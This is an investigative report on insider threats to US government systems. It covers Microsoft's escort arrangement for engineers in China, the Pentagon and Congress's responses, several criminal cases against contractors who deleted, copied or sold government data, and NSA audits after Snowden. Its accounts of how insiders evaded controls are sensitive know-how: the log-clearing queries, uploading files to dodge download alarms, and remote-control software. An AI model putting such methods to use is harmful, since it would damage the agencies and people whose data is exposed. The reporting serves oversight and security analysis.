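The Pentagon grades cloud data by Impact Level, and the escorts worked on systems at levels 4 and 5. These levels cover sensitive but unclassified material, including data that directly supports military operations. The government says that losing control of data in the equivalent civilian category could have a "severe or catastrophic" effect. Some coverage overstated the sensitivity of these systems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems* refers to "classified networks",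 but the Pentagon's IT agency told ProPublica that it used escorts only in unclassified environments.

Insight Global advertised for an escort in January 2025 at $18 to $28 an hour. The lower rate comes to about $37,000 a year for full-time work. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and the advertisement listed specific technical skills as "highly preferred" or "nice to have". Many escorts had recently left the military and already had clearances, so employers didn't have to wait for new ones.

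The current escort estimated that Insight Global's team had about 50 people and handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China, which is consistent with the escort's separate estimate of dozens of tickets a week from China. Both estimates come from one employee of one staffing firm. They cover federal networks in general, so they don't show how many sessions involved the Pentagon, and they leave out the other firms' escorts.

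### Whether the escorts could judge the commands

"We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," the escort told ProPublica. The escort gave the example of an engineer sending an update that would let an outsider into the network. The escort thought someone would certainly catch it, but perhaps only after the damage was done.

Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, largely agreed about what escorts could detect. If an engineer sent a script called "fix_servers.sh" that did something malicious, he wrote, the escorts "would have no idea". His admission carries weight because he defended the arrangement and thought the risk was low. He saw escorts mainly as a way to stop engineers from accidentally or deliberately viewing passwords, customer data and personal information.

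Microsoft said in defense of the system that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems. This is true in that they didn't type the commands, but it offers little protection if the escort enters whatever the engineer sends. The company also said that escorts received training on protecting data, preventing harm and using the system's specific commands. The serving escort said the training came nowhere near closing the gap, partly because the work varied so much from ticket to ticket.

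Microsoft also pointed to Lockbox, an internal process in which a Microsoft employee in the United States reviews requests for safety. Lockbox could be a serious safeguard, but the company declined to explain how it works. If reviewers see only a description of the job, a harmful script with an innocent name could pass. But if they read the script and know the product, much of the criticism of the escorts is weaker, because someone qualified has already checked the script.

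Microsoft's other defenses were audit logs and automated code reviews. Logs help investigators trace events, and the risk of discovery may discourage some people, but logs do not stop a command from running. Automated reviews can catch known types of weaknesses in code. Microsoft did not say whether these reviews also covered commands that an escort pasted in during a session.

Nair considered these controls strict enough that the "residual risk is minimal". Erickson argued that an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems through an escort. Both men had helped build the program, but they knew its technical limits better than most of its critics. Neither gave ProPublica a way to check his claim, such as the results of a test with deliberately harmful commands.

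Erickson also saw no reason to suspect engineers more because of the country they lived in. That is reasonable as a judgment of individuals, but the main worry about China is coercion. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that a Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security services. He said the services could also place an intelligence officer in one of the jobs.

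Federal maintenance guidelines set a higher standard for escorts than Microsoft did. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, had advised that maintenance workers without the right clearance or US citizenship should have an escort who is cleared, authorized and "technically qualified". NIST was describing on-site maintenance, such as a technician visiting a restricted office. Its stated aim was to deny these workers "visual and electronic access" to sensitive information.

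An escort in an office can achieve much of that aim by watching where a visitor goes and what he looks at, but an escort in the cloud has to understand the commands. Erickson acknowledged that only the people who worked on a Microsoft service knew how to fix its underlying problems, so a fully qualified escort would need much of the expertise Microsoft was trying to avoid hiring twice. Checking a repair is usually easier than devising one, and a specialist in each product might have been able to supervise several engineers, though Microsoft would still have had to pay for the specialists.

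Microsoft's system put a second person in every session, much as the House committee had wanted for the NSA's file transfers. But an escort had a harder job than someone watching a transfer, because the escort had to work out what a piece of code would do. Experiments are a far better way than interviews to measure how often reviewers manage that.

### What Microsoft told the government

Microsoft maintains that it disclosed escorting to the government and that the government approved it. When Dudley first asked the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's IT agency, a spokesman contacted more than three dozen people there and told her, "Literally no one seems to know anything about this." According to ProPublica's podcast, Microsoft then suggested that the agency search for the word "escort" in the company's security plan. A few days later DISA acknowledged that it used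 escorts in "select unclassified environments".

ProPublica later obtained the plan that Microsoft had submitted on February 28, 2025. The passage on "Escorted Access" is about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page document. In a few paragraphs, Microsoft explained that a screened operator would escort staff who had not passed its screening when they needed access to the government cloud. The plan does not mention China or foreign engineers, although the unscreened staff included foreigners working abroad. It also omits that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing firm.

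An official reading that passage could easily have pictured an American technician whose background check was still under way. Microsoft had told the Pentagon that it used escorts, but not whom they were escorting. The company may therefore be right that it disclosed the system, and Pentagon officials may be honest when they say they had no idea. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, blamed the failure partly on not asking the vendor "the perfect question", though he also wanted Microsoft to admit that it was wrong.

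The government still had several chances to find out. Crowley's account implies that Pentagon officials knew about the global workforce from the start, since they raised the citizenship problem with him, but he doesn't claim to have told them that engineers in China would do the work. Schiller complained to a Pentagon hotline and to members of Congress in 2024. DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three other people connected to Insight Global under oath, then closed the case that August and passed the information to the agency's management. Nobody has explained what management did with it. The serving escort also warned Microsoft repeatedly, most recently in April 2025.

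The government's reviewers relied heavily on what Microsoft chose to tell them. FedRAMP and the Pentagon use outside assessors to check a vendor's security, and the vendor chooses and pays the assessor. Microsoft hired Kratos, and told ProPublica that it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos said, "You're paying for the outcome you want." Kratos strongly denied this and pointed to its accreditation by an independent industry group. Kratos did not say whether its assessors knew that the unscreened workers might be foreign.

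DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. Its reviewers either understood who was behind the escorts and accepted a practice that undercut the Pentagon's citizenship rule, or approved a method of access without finding out who would use it. Both possibilities reflect badly on the agency's oversight. The Online News Association, summarizing Dudley's 2026 follow-up for its journalism awards, describes a wider problem in which FedRAMP deferred to Microsoft even when reviewers had serious concerns about its products.

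### Other agencies and other cloud companies

A week after its first article, which covered the Pentagon's systems, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had also used escorted engineers in China to maintain its Government Community Cloud, a service for sensitive but unclassified information. Its users included parts of the departments of Justice, Treasury and Commerce, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Education. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division had used it to support criminal and civil investigations.

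FedRAMP had approved this service for data of "moderate" impact, a lower grade than the Pentagon data at levels 4 and 5. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the NSA, warned that a foreign service could use what it learned there to "swim upstream" into more sensitive systems. Microsoft confirmed that it had used a similar escort arrangement and said it would take "similar steps" to those it took for the Pentagon, but declined to describe them.

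Among the other large cloud companies, Amazon said it did not use "personnel in China to support federal contracts", and Oracle said it used no Chinese support for federal customers. Neither statement rules out escorted engineers in other countries. Google gave a broader denial, saying it had no escort program and that the people supporting its sensitive systems met the government's requirements for location, citizenship and clearance.

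If Google's statement is accurate, a cloud provider can serve the government without escorts. That weakens Crowley's claim about cost, though the two companies may have had different amounts of federal work or started with different workforces. No public audit has checked any of the three replies.

### The Pentagon's response and the new rules

On July 18, three days after the first article, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China to support the Pentagon's cloud, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access Pentagon systems. He also ordered a review, and the Pentagon allotted two weeks for it, according to the government-technology site MeriTalk.

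The policy was narrower than Hegseth's post suggested. In August his office told ProPublica that using escorted foreign engineers with "view-only" rights for "infrastructure support" might still be an acceptable risk, depending partly on their country of origin. Microsoft has staff in India and the European Union working on the Pentagon's cloud, and it had declined to say who would replace the engineers in China or whether it would keep using escorts.

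Late that month Hegseth announced that the department had sent Microsoft a letter of concern over a "breach of trust". ProPublica explains that this is a warning less serious than a cure notice, which can lead the government to end a contract if the company doesn't fix the problem. The Pentagon did not publish the letter. Hegseth also ordered an outside audit of the escort program, which was to examine code that Chinese nationals had submitted, and opened a new investigation into whether Microsoft's employees in China had compromised national security. He wanted to know whether "they put anything in the code that we didn't know about".

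In September the Pentagon changed its security requirements for cloud companies. According to ProPublica, only people from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on Pentagon cloud systems, and an escort must be "technically qualified" in the technology involved. Audit logs must identify the escort and the escorted person, including that person's country of origin, and record the commands and any changed settings.

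The rule on logs closes a gap that also appeared when Snowden used a colleague's certificate. If a log names both the escort and the engineer, an investigator can find every command a particular engineer supplied. But someone who understands the system must still read the log to recognize a harmful command.

The requirement for qualified escorts addresses the central complaint about Microsoft's system, but its effect will depend on how the Pentagon checks compliance. Microsoft and Insight Global claimed that their escorts already had suitable skills and training. If companies can certify their own escorts, the new rule could leave the same people in the same jobs.

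### The ban in the 2025 defense law

On December 18, 2025, President Trump signed the annual defense policy law, which includes a ban aimed at the escort arrangement. The ban, which lawyers and analysts cite as section 1692, requires the defense secretary to deny people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea direct or indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud systems, according to ProPublica. A later defense secretary could have relaxed the September rule without Congress, but can't lawfully lift this ban alone.

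Published summaries disagree about whether the ban depends on where a person works or on citizenship. ProPublica describes it as covering anyone "based in" the listed countries. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), an analysis written for government contractors, describes a ban on citizens of those countries, even under American supervision. A Chinese citizen who is a U.S. permanent resident and works in Seattle would be covered only if the ban depends on citizenship, while an Indian engineer working in Shanghai would be covered only if it depends on location.

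GovWin's wording closely follows an earlier House proposal, Representative Elise Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), so it may describe a version that Congress later changed. Her proposal defined indirect access broadly, to include receiving information about a system's configuration, network layout, security controls or access logs. By that definition, an engineer in China would have had indirect access as soon as an escort described a fault in enough detail for him to fix it. Microsoft's assurance that its engineers had no direct access would not have been enough to comply. The "view-only" rights that the Pentagon had considered in August would not have complied either, at least for engineers from the listed countries.

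Stefanik also wanted the Pentagon to review its existing cloud contracts, find out which had let unauthorized people gain access, and count how many of those people were citizens of the listed countries. According to GovWin, the law requires a review of contracts. A published count would be much better than one escort's estimates.

The law also required Hegseth to brief the congressional defense committees by June 1, 2026, and then once a year for three years. The yearly briefings must cover how well the controls work and any security incidents. The committees can ask what the Pentagon found, even if the findings aren't made public. Congress could add further rules in the next annual defense bill. Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a House committee sent its version to the full House on June 15, 2026.

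The December law also orders the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires, which the law explicitly defines to include model weights. This requirement, in Section 1513, appears in Counsel Stack's *Defense Information Assurance Program*. The framework must cover insider threats, tampering and theft. The section covers some of the same kinds of abuse as the escort reporting, though it is not a response to the escorts. The Pentagon must then require companies that develop, deploy, store or host the systems to follow the framework. Congress asked for a progress update within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026.

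The ban in section 1692 should also protect AI models that run on the Pentagon's cloud, because it restricts access to the cloud system as a whole. But it would not stop a cleared American administrator from copying a model or changing its instructions.

### Whether anyone misused the access

Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer used an escort to sabotage a government system or steal from one. ProPublica wrote that it was difficult to know whether escorted engineers had ever carried out a cyberattack against the government. Coker, who understands how intelligence services think, wondered whether the arrangement might explain some of the attacks the United States had suffered, but he offered no evidence that it did.

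Two known Chinese attacks involved Microsoft products, but neither gives much support to the guess that escorts played a role. In 2023 hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated the theft, blamed security lapses at Microsoft and did not mention escorts in its published report. Sherman and Coker sat on the board, and neither remembered it discussing escorts. If the investigators didn't know to ask about escorts, they can't have ruled out a role for them, but they did find a way in that required no escort.

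In July 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers exploited weaknesses in SharePoint to break into the systems of hundreds of companies and agencies. ProPublica then reported that a team in China had maintained SharePoint for years, including the version the hackers attacked, which customers install on their own servers. It is unclear whether anyone on that team had a role in the attack. Microsoft said that an engineer in the United States supervised the team, that managers reviewed its code, and that it was already moving the work elsewhere.

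SharePoint also shows the limits of escort rules. Engineers in China were fixing the product before customers installed it, so the team's code could end up on a government server without a foreign engineer joining a support session there. Crowley made a similar point to FedRAMP about IBM. A ban on foreign maintenance of the Pentagon's cloud does not by itself determine who may write the software that agencies use elsewhere.

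The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nothing happened. Snowden's copying became public because he gave the files to journalists and identified himself, whereas a spy would try to stay hidden. Hundreds of interactions a month would add up to thousands within about a year, and no independent reviewer has published even a sample of the commands. The engineers could also have passed on what they learned about the government's systems without entering any harmful commands, and an audit of the code would not detect that.

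On the other hand, the sessions left recordings and logs, and an engineer who planted something malicious would have risked exposing a useful source of information. Chinese hackers were also getting into Microsoft's products by other means, so they may not have needed the escorts. None of this is enough to estimate how likely misuse was.

The Pentagon's investigation and the outside audit are the most likely to give a better answer, because the people running them could examine the logs and the code. In December 2025 the Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked about the status of either. By mid-July 2026 it was still telling ProPublica that it couldn't comment on whether the investigation had found anything.

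## Criminal cases: contractors who deleted, sold, leaked or took control

Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer working through a Microsoft escort misused the access. Courts have established misuse by several other contractors, who either confessed or were convicted by a jury. Some of them deleted government databases, sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, lent an identity to somebody in China or released sewage into rivers. Snowden, who has never stood trial, is not known to have done any of these things.

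An indictment requires only that a grand jury find probable cause. A guilty plea establishes the counts the defendant admits, often leaving the others unproved, and a guilty verdict establishes the counts on which the jury convicts. The case against the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter includes an indictment, a plea and a verdict, so some of what follows about them is proven and some is still allegation.

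### How two convicted hackers got the job

The Akhters were engineers at Opexus, a Washington company that provides software to more than 45 federal agencies. One of its products manages audits and investigations, and another tracks requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Opexus also stores some agencies' data on its own servers in Ashburn, Virginia.

The brothers had abused contractor jobs before. Sohaib took passport and visa records from State Department systems in 2014 while doing computer support for its consular bureau, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg News story. One of the records belonged to a federal agent who was investigating him. The brothers also planned to install a device at the department for remote access so they could make and sell false passports and visas. Muneeb,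 then a contractor at the Department of Homeland Security, broke into a cosmetics company's website and stole thousands of customers' card numbers. Both pleaded guilty in June 2015. A judge sentenced Muneeb to three years and three months in prison and Sohaib to two years, according to *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the 2026 verdict.

Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024, when their guilty pleas were more than eight years old. In CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, a spokesperson said the company had run seven-year checks on both men, and called these consistent with government and industry standards. Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years, which would have caught both convictions. A web search would also have found them, since the press had covered the 2015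 case widely.

Even a seven-year background check at Muneeb's hiring could have raised a question, because it would have reached back to October 2016, when he was about a year into a 39-month sentence. Nobody has explained whether Opexus asked what he was doing then.

Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus hired him on the understanding that he would receive certain clearances. He said he never received them and the company moved him from task to task. When it wanted him to work with the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, the agency required its own background check. Five people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the FDIC found the convictions and warned Opexus's head of information security that the brothers were insider threats. Opexus has not said how it learned of the convictions. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the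 FDIC's check found what the company's had missed, but Muneeb had already been at Opexus for sixteen months.

### Fifty-six minutes on February 18, 2025

Opexus dismissed both brothers in an online meeting at about 4:50 p.m. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), in which prosecutors call Opexus "Company-1", gives a minute-by-minute account of what followed. In the same minute as the dismissal, the company disabled Sohaib's Windows account. It also cut his remote connection but left Muneeb's account active.

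Five minutes later Sohaib tried and failed to get into the network. Muneeb got in and told his brother he was still connected. At 4:56 Muneeb opened an agency's database, blocked other users from connecting to or changing it, and deleted it. Two minutes later he deleted a live DHS database. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases. Many held FOIA records, and some held sensitive investigative files.

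Prosecutors allege that the brothers used an AI tool when they didn't know the commands. At 4:59 Muneeb asked it how to clear the logs of database servers after deleting databases, and at 5:44 how to clear the event logs of a Windows server. Three days later, according to the indictment, a co-conspirator wiped both men's company laptops by reinstalling the operating system.

None of this required much skill. Muneeb had a working account and a list of databases, and nobody stopped him for an hour. Cybersecurity staff at one affected agency compared the brothers' tactics to those of state-backed hackers, according to Claims Journal, but the timeline gives that comparison little support.

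Investigators also had a recording of the brothers talking. At 5:14 Sohaib said that the authorities would probably raid the place, and Muneeb answered that he would clean up. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Teams becomes key witness in government database wipe crime*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica, human resources had recorded the dismissal on Microsoft Teams and left the call within two minutes of firing the twins, who forgot to hang up. The open call probably also explains why Bloomberg described the deletions as happening during the meeting, while prosecutors place them after the firing.

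Mandiant, a Google-owned cybersecurity company that investigated the breach in early 2025, found that Muneeb had deleted a General Services Administration database and 33 others. Prosecutors, who had almost nine months to investigate before a grand jury first indicted him in November 2025, put the number at about 96. No published source reconciles the two figures.

### Files and passwords

At 6:22 that evening, according to the indictment, Muneeb copied about 1,805 files from his company laptop to a USB drive. The files belonged to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints of discrimination at work. Cutting off his account would have prevented the deletions but would not have protected files he already had at home. Prosecutors also accuse him of stealing Internal Revenue Service (IRS) records, including tax information on at least 450 people and at least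 100 confidential reports related to other agencies' safeguards for tax data.

On February 1, more than two weeks before the dismissal gave either brother a grievance, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint through the EEOC's public website, which Opexus maintained. Sohaib looked it up in the database and gave it to him, and somebody then used it to get into that person's email. A well-designed website stores only a scrambled form of each password so that even its administrators can't read it, but Opexus's engineers could evidently read this one.

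Muneeb allegedly transferred about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network to his own computers. Many people use one password for several accounts, and prosecutors allege that he got into victims' email hundreds of times and tried to get into their airline, hotel and bank accounts. Federal agents searched Sohaib's home on March 12, 2025, and Claims Journal reports that agents seized both brothers' devices that month. But according to the indictment, Muneeb was still using the stolen passwords in December. He had kept copies on a laptop, a phone, an external drive and a cloud account. The two wire-fraud counts concern an airline ticket bought with a victim's miles and an attempt to log in to another victim's account, both on December 1.

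Opexus could close its own accounts, but agencies have to cancel the cards and laptops they issue. According to the indictment, Muneeb tried at least three times to get into a DHS-owned laptop two days after the dismissal, and he took a government identity card with him when he drove to Texas on February 24.

### What the agencies lost

Agencies told Bloomberg that they had lost FOIA requests filed during the four days beginning February 14, which suggests that Opexus restored its systems from a backup made around then. At the Export-Import Bank, the outage affected every request submitted between February 18 and March 18. Opexus's investigators found that some data was permanently lost.

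Opexus told customers in an email that it had no evidence that the former employees had taken sensitive customer information, but Mandiant found the 1,805 copied files. The agency staff who compared the two statements wrote that the contradiction raised "serious concerns" about Opexus's honesty. The published extracts don't show whether Opexus knew of the copying when it sent the email.

Sohaib also emailed dozens of federal employees on the day he lost his job. He claimed that Opexus let people without clearances work on agencies' data and that everyone used the same username and password to reach the databases. He had an obvious motive to embarrass the company, but the FBI widened its investigation to cover his claims. A shared login would be a serious fault because logs could not show which person at Opexus had issued a command.

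Opexus admitted to CyberScoop that it had mishandled the dismissals, and it retrained its human resources staff. The people who hired the twins no longer work there. In early 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate's health, education and labor committee, asked the company why it had not cut off the twins' access immediately, what safeguards limited deletion, and whether it had recovered the databases. In his letter, included in the Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Seeks Answers on Opexus Cyber Breach, Calls for More Safeguards*, he noted that Opexus was certified under FedRAMP, which requires contractors to have policies for screening staff. Microsoft's escort program had also gone through FedRAMP certification.

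### One plea, one verdict and no published sentence

Agents arrested the brothers on December 3, 2025 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*), nine and a half months after the deletions.

On April 15, 2026, both men signed plea agreements and statements of facts. The judge questioned Muneeb first and accepted his plea. Sohaib answered most of the same questions, but when the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, he said "no", and his plea ended there. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), he then chose to represent himself and argued that the jury should not see the statement he had signed. The judge ruled against him on May 1 because the agreement took effect when Sohaib signed it, and in it he had given up the usual protection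 that keeps plea negotiations out of a trial. Prosecutors could use the statement but had to remove every reference to the abandoned plea.

On May 7 the jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and possessing firearms as a convicted felon. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention a fourth charge, witness tampering. It attributes the deletions to "the brothers", but the indictment attributes them all to Muneeb because Sohaib was locked out, and the jury held Sohaib responsible as a conspirator.

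Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Apart from the conspiracy, the only computer-fraud counts against him in the indictment concern the DHS database and the EEOC files. His plea does not cover the theft of IRS records or the identity-theft charges, which remain allegations. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that Muneeb has written to the court by hand from prison to try to withdraw the plea, calling his lawyer ineffective. The department's page still listed the plea when staff updated it on July 10.

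These records do not include a sentence for either brother. The department first gave September 9, 2026, as Sohaib's sentencing date. Its case page lists only one hearing, on December 16, and does not name the brother it concerns. Sohaib faces at most 21 years, but his maximum was six before prosecutors added the gun charge, so the 21-year figure is a poor guide to how the law treats the deletion of government data.

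### Martin and Littlejohn at Booz Allen

Harold Martin and Charles Littlejohn both worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, Snowden's last employer in the United States, and copied government files without damaging the systems that held them.

Martin was a computer security specialist who worked for at least seven contractors over more than two decades and held a Top Secret clearance. From the late 1990s he took classified papers and digital files home, many of them from the NSA. The FBI found them in his house, a shed and his car when it searched his Maryland property in August 2016. Prosecutors estimated early in the case that he had 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified.

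Harold Martin, a former National Security Agency contractor, pleaded guilty in 2019 to willfully keeping national defense information, one of the twenty counts against him, and a judge sentenced him to nine years. His lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder, and prosecutors never showed that he had given any of the material to anyone. The plea did not explain how he took so much out of secure buildings for so long.

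Martin seems to have come to the NSA's attention after twenty years because of Twitter messages he sent to strangers. No alarm at the agency led investigators to him. Politico later reported that researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had received odd messages from an account they traced to Martin, and had told the NSA. It reported that the messages came shortly before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools in August 2016. Nobody has publicly tied Martin to the group.

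Littlejohn worked on IRS data. According to the Justice Department, he wanted Donald Trump's tax returns and ran deliberately broad searches in an IRS database to hide whose records he was after. He uploaded the data to a private website to avoid IRS controls designed to detect large downloads, then saved it to his own devices, including an iPod. He gave Trump's returns to *The New York Times* in 2019 and the records of thousands of the country's richest people to ProPublica in 2020.

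His job already gave him the access he needed for the searches. Investigators had the published articles to start from, but prosecutors did not charge him until September 2023, about five years after he began. He pleaded guilty to one count of disclosing tax information and was sentenced to five years in prison, the maximum for that count. At his sentencing, he argued that he had acted because he believed the public deserved to know.

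In January 2026 the Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, canceled all its contracts with Booz Allen. It cited Littlejohn's theft, which it estimated had affected about 406,000 taxpayers. The 31 contracts were worth $4.8 million a year, a very small part of the company's revenue of around $12 billion. Booz Allen replied that it had cooperated with the investigation and could not monitor what its staff did on government networks. The reply is plausible, which is a problem because the company chose and supervised Littlejohn but only the government could see his searches.

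### Williams and the sale of hacking tools

Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defense company L3Harris. Trenchant finds security flaws in software and builds tools to exploit them for the United States and its closest allies. Williams had nearly unrestricted access to the division's internal network. Between 2022 and 2025 he copied at least eight components of Trenchant's tools and sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. He signed contracts that promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, plus further payments for technical support.

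TechCrunch reported that the company put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry when it suspected a leak, and that he dismissed a developer who denied any involvement. The FBI eventually questioned Williams. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to a little over seven years.

L3Harris put its losses at $35 million. The full harm is harder to estimate because the buyers could use the tools against anyone running the flawed software, including the governments that had paid for the tools. Williams stole from his employer's own network, so those governments had even less chance of noticing the theft than the NSA had with Martin.

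### Somebody else at the keyboard

Minh Vong, of Bowie, Maryland, let someone else use his access. In 2023 a Virginia company hired him as a software developer on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He falsely claimed a degree and sixteen years of experience. He showed the company a real US passport, and the FAA approved him for a government identity card. The company then sent him a laptop, and he installed remote-control software on it. A man living in Shenyang, in northeastern China, used the software to sign in and do the work.

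The contract was for an application that agencies used to handle sensitive national defense information. Vong's employer paid him more than $28,000 over about four months, and he shared the money with his partners abroad. He had similar arrangements with at least 13 companies between 2021 and 2024, which together paid more than $970,000. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and in December 2025 a judge sentenced him to 15 months.

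Prosecutors charged fraud over wages and did not accuse anyone of sabotaging or stealing from the FAA. The developer in Shenyang may only have wanted the salary, but he was in much the same position as Microsoft's engineers in China, except that nobody watched his sessions and the government did not know he existed.

Checks on Vong himself would have found little, because he was a citizen using his own name. An in-person programming test or software that detects remote control of a laptop might have exposed him.

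### Boden and the sewage pumps

Vitek Boden worked for Hunter Watertech, the company that installed radio-controlled equipment at 142 sewage pumping stations for Maroochy Shire, a council on Australia's Queensland coast. He left in December 1999 and asked the council for a job, which it refused. Over the next few months pumps stopped when they should have run, alarms failed to sound and stations lost contact with the central computer. Around 800,000 liters of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

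The council and the company first suspected a fault in the new equipment. A Hunter Watertech engineer then recorded the radio traffic and noticed commands that seemed to come from a pumping station that was working normally. When he blocked that station's identity, the intruder switched to another. In April 2000 police stopped Boden's car and found a radio and a laptop carrying the company's control software. In 2001 a jury convicted him of offenses including dozens of unauthorized uses of the system, and he received two years in prison.

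Closing Boden's account would not have stopped him, because the pumping stations accepted commands from any radio that used the right settings and identified itself as part of the network. He knew the settings from installing the equipment. Changing them after he left would have shut him out, at least until he worked out the new ones.

### The cases side by side

Deleting a database counts here as the crudest form of altering a system. The last column gives the time from the start of the abuse to the arrest or charge, unless otherwise noted.

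| Person | Role | Abuse | Motive | How he was caught | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter | Engineers at Opexus, just dismissed | Alter (deletion); copy | Revenge; money from stolen passwords | Outages, server records and a recorded call | Outages began at once; arrests after nine and a half months |
| Harold Martin | Security specialist at several contractors | Copy | Hoarding, according to his lawyers | A tip about Twitter messages | About twenty years |
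| Charles Littlejohn | Booz Allen consultant at the IRS | Copy | Political conviction | Investigation after news articles | About five years |
| Peter Williams | General manager at L3Harris Trenchant | Copy, then sell | Money | FBI investigation of a leak | About three years |
| Minh Vong | Hired as a developer for the FAA | Operate, by a person he let in | Money | Federal fraud investigation | About four months on the FAA contract; other jobs from 2021 to 2024 |
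| Vitek Boden | Former engineer for the equipment supplier | Operate; alter (alarms) | Apparently revenge over a job refusal | Engineer's monitoring, then a police stop | About two to three months |

### Who gets caught

The two abuses discovered fastest had obvious effects. Agencies noticed when their FOIA software stopped working, and residents noticed sewage. Martin left every original in place, and the NSA did not find him for about twenty years. Littlejohn's copying became known because he wanted the tax records published. Had he kept them or sold them privately, investigators would have had no articles to start from.

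None of these men quietly changed a system so that it kept running but gave wrong answers. Contractors may rarely try this, or owners may equally be failing to notice it, because a plausible wrong answer causes no outage and leaves no file missing. Prosecutions can't show which explanation is right. This is a serious gap for anyone applying these cases to AI models, in which a small change could be hard to see.

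The list also over-represents careless offenders. The Akhters left a recorded call running while they discussed the evidence, and Boden drove around with the control software in his car. A contractor who copied files once, told nobody and never used them in a traceable way would probably not appear in any court record.

Prosecutors' decisions also affect which cases are on record. They may decline a case that would force an agency to discuss secrets in open court, or one where the suspect lives beyond their reach, as the developer in Shenyang does. A company may prefer to dismiss an employee quietly. The Opexus breach became public three months after it happened only because reporters obtained documents the company had not published. The times in the table are likely to be shorter than those for contractor abuse in general, because undiscovered cases have no end date to measure.

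## Audits and statistics: were the safeguards built, and how common are such cases

Prosecutions cover only people who were caught, but auditors can check whether safeguards such as locked server racks are in place even where nobody is under suspicion. The NSA offers the best public test of whether promised safeguards were built, because its managers announced specific ones after Snowden's leaks and two inspectors general then spent years checking on them.

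### What the NSA promised in 2013

In August 2013 Keith Alexander told an audience at Fordham University that the NSA would get rid of most of its system administrators. According to ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators*, he wanted to cut their number by about 90 percent, from 1,000 to 100. The Washington Times (2013) reported that a cloud system would take over moving and storing sensitive data, which Alexander thought machines did better than people.

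He also introduced a two-person rule. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) describes such a rule as generally requiring another employee's approval before any employee or contractor can access sensitive information. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Protecting Against Leakers*, estimated that two-person control can double personnel costs, and he thought the best defense was to need fewer trusted people. He approved of Alexander's cut but thought it came too late.

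Cutting a thousand administrators to a hundred would leave fewer people who might misuse their access, but those hundred would control the automation that replaced the others. Each could do more damage than before, so the cut makes a second person's approval more important.

These two promises were part of a larger campaign called Secure the Net, which the NSA began in June 2013. It grew to 40 initiatives, and the agency set a June 2015 deadline for all of them. One aimed to reduce the number of data transfer agents, the people authorized to move files on or off a system with removable media such as USB drives.

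### What the Pentagon's auditors found in 2016

In June 2015 the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of the 40 Secure-the-Net initiatives. Congress wanted an outside check, which led to the Defense Department inspector general's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The report was secret until the government released a redacted version under the Freedom of Information Act in 2017 (Government Executive, 2017).

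The auditors worked from January to July 2016. They picked the seven initiatives they thought mattered most for controlling privileged access, and visited four sites: NSA headquarters, NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. The sites were not a statistical sample, so the findings can't be projected onto the whole agency. The auditors did not visit Hawaii, where Snowden had worked.

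| Initiative | Verdict | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Design a new model for system administration | Done | Tiers of access matched to each administrator's tasks, in place by December 2014 |
| Count the system administrators | Done | The NSA sorted them into three tiers and removed rights from some who didn't need them |
| Require two people for access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly done | Unlocked server racks and sensitive equipment at three of the four sites |
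| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly done | Not extended to all high-risk users, and no formal process for choosing who came first |
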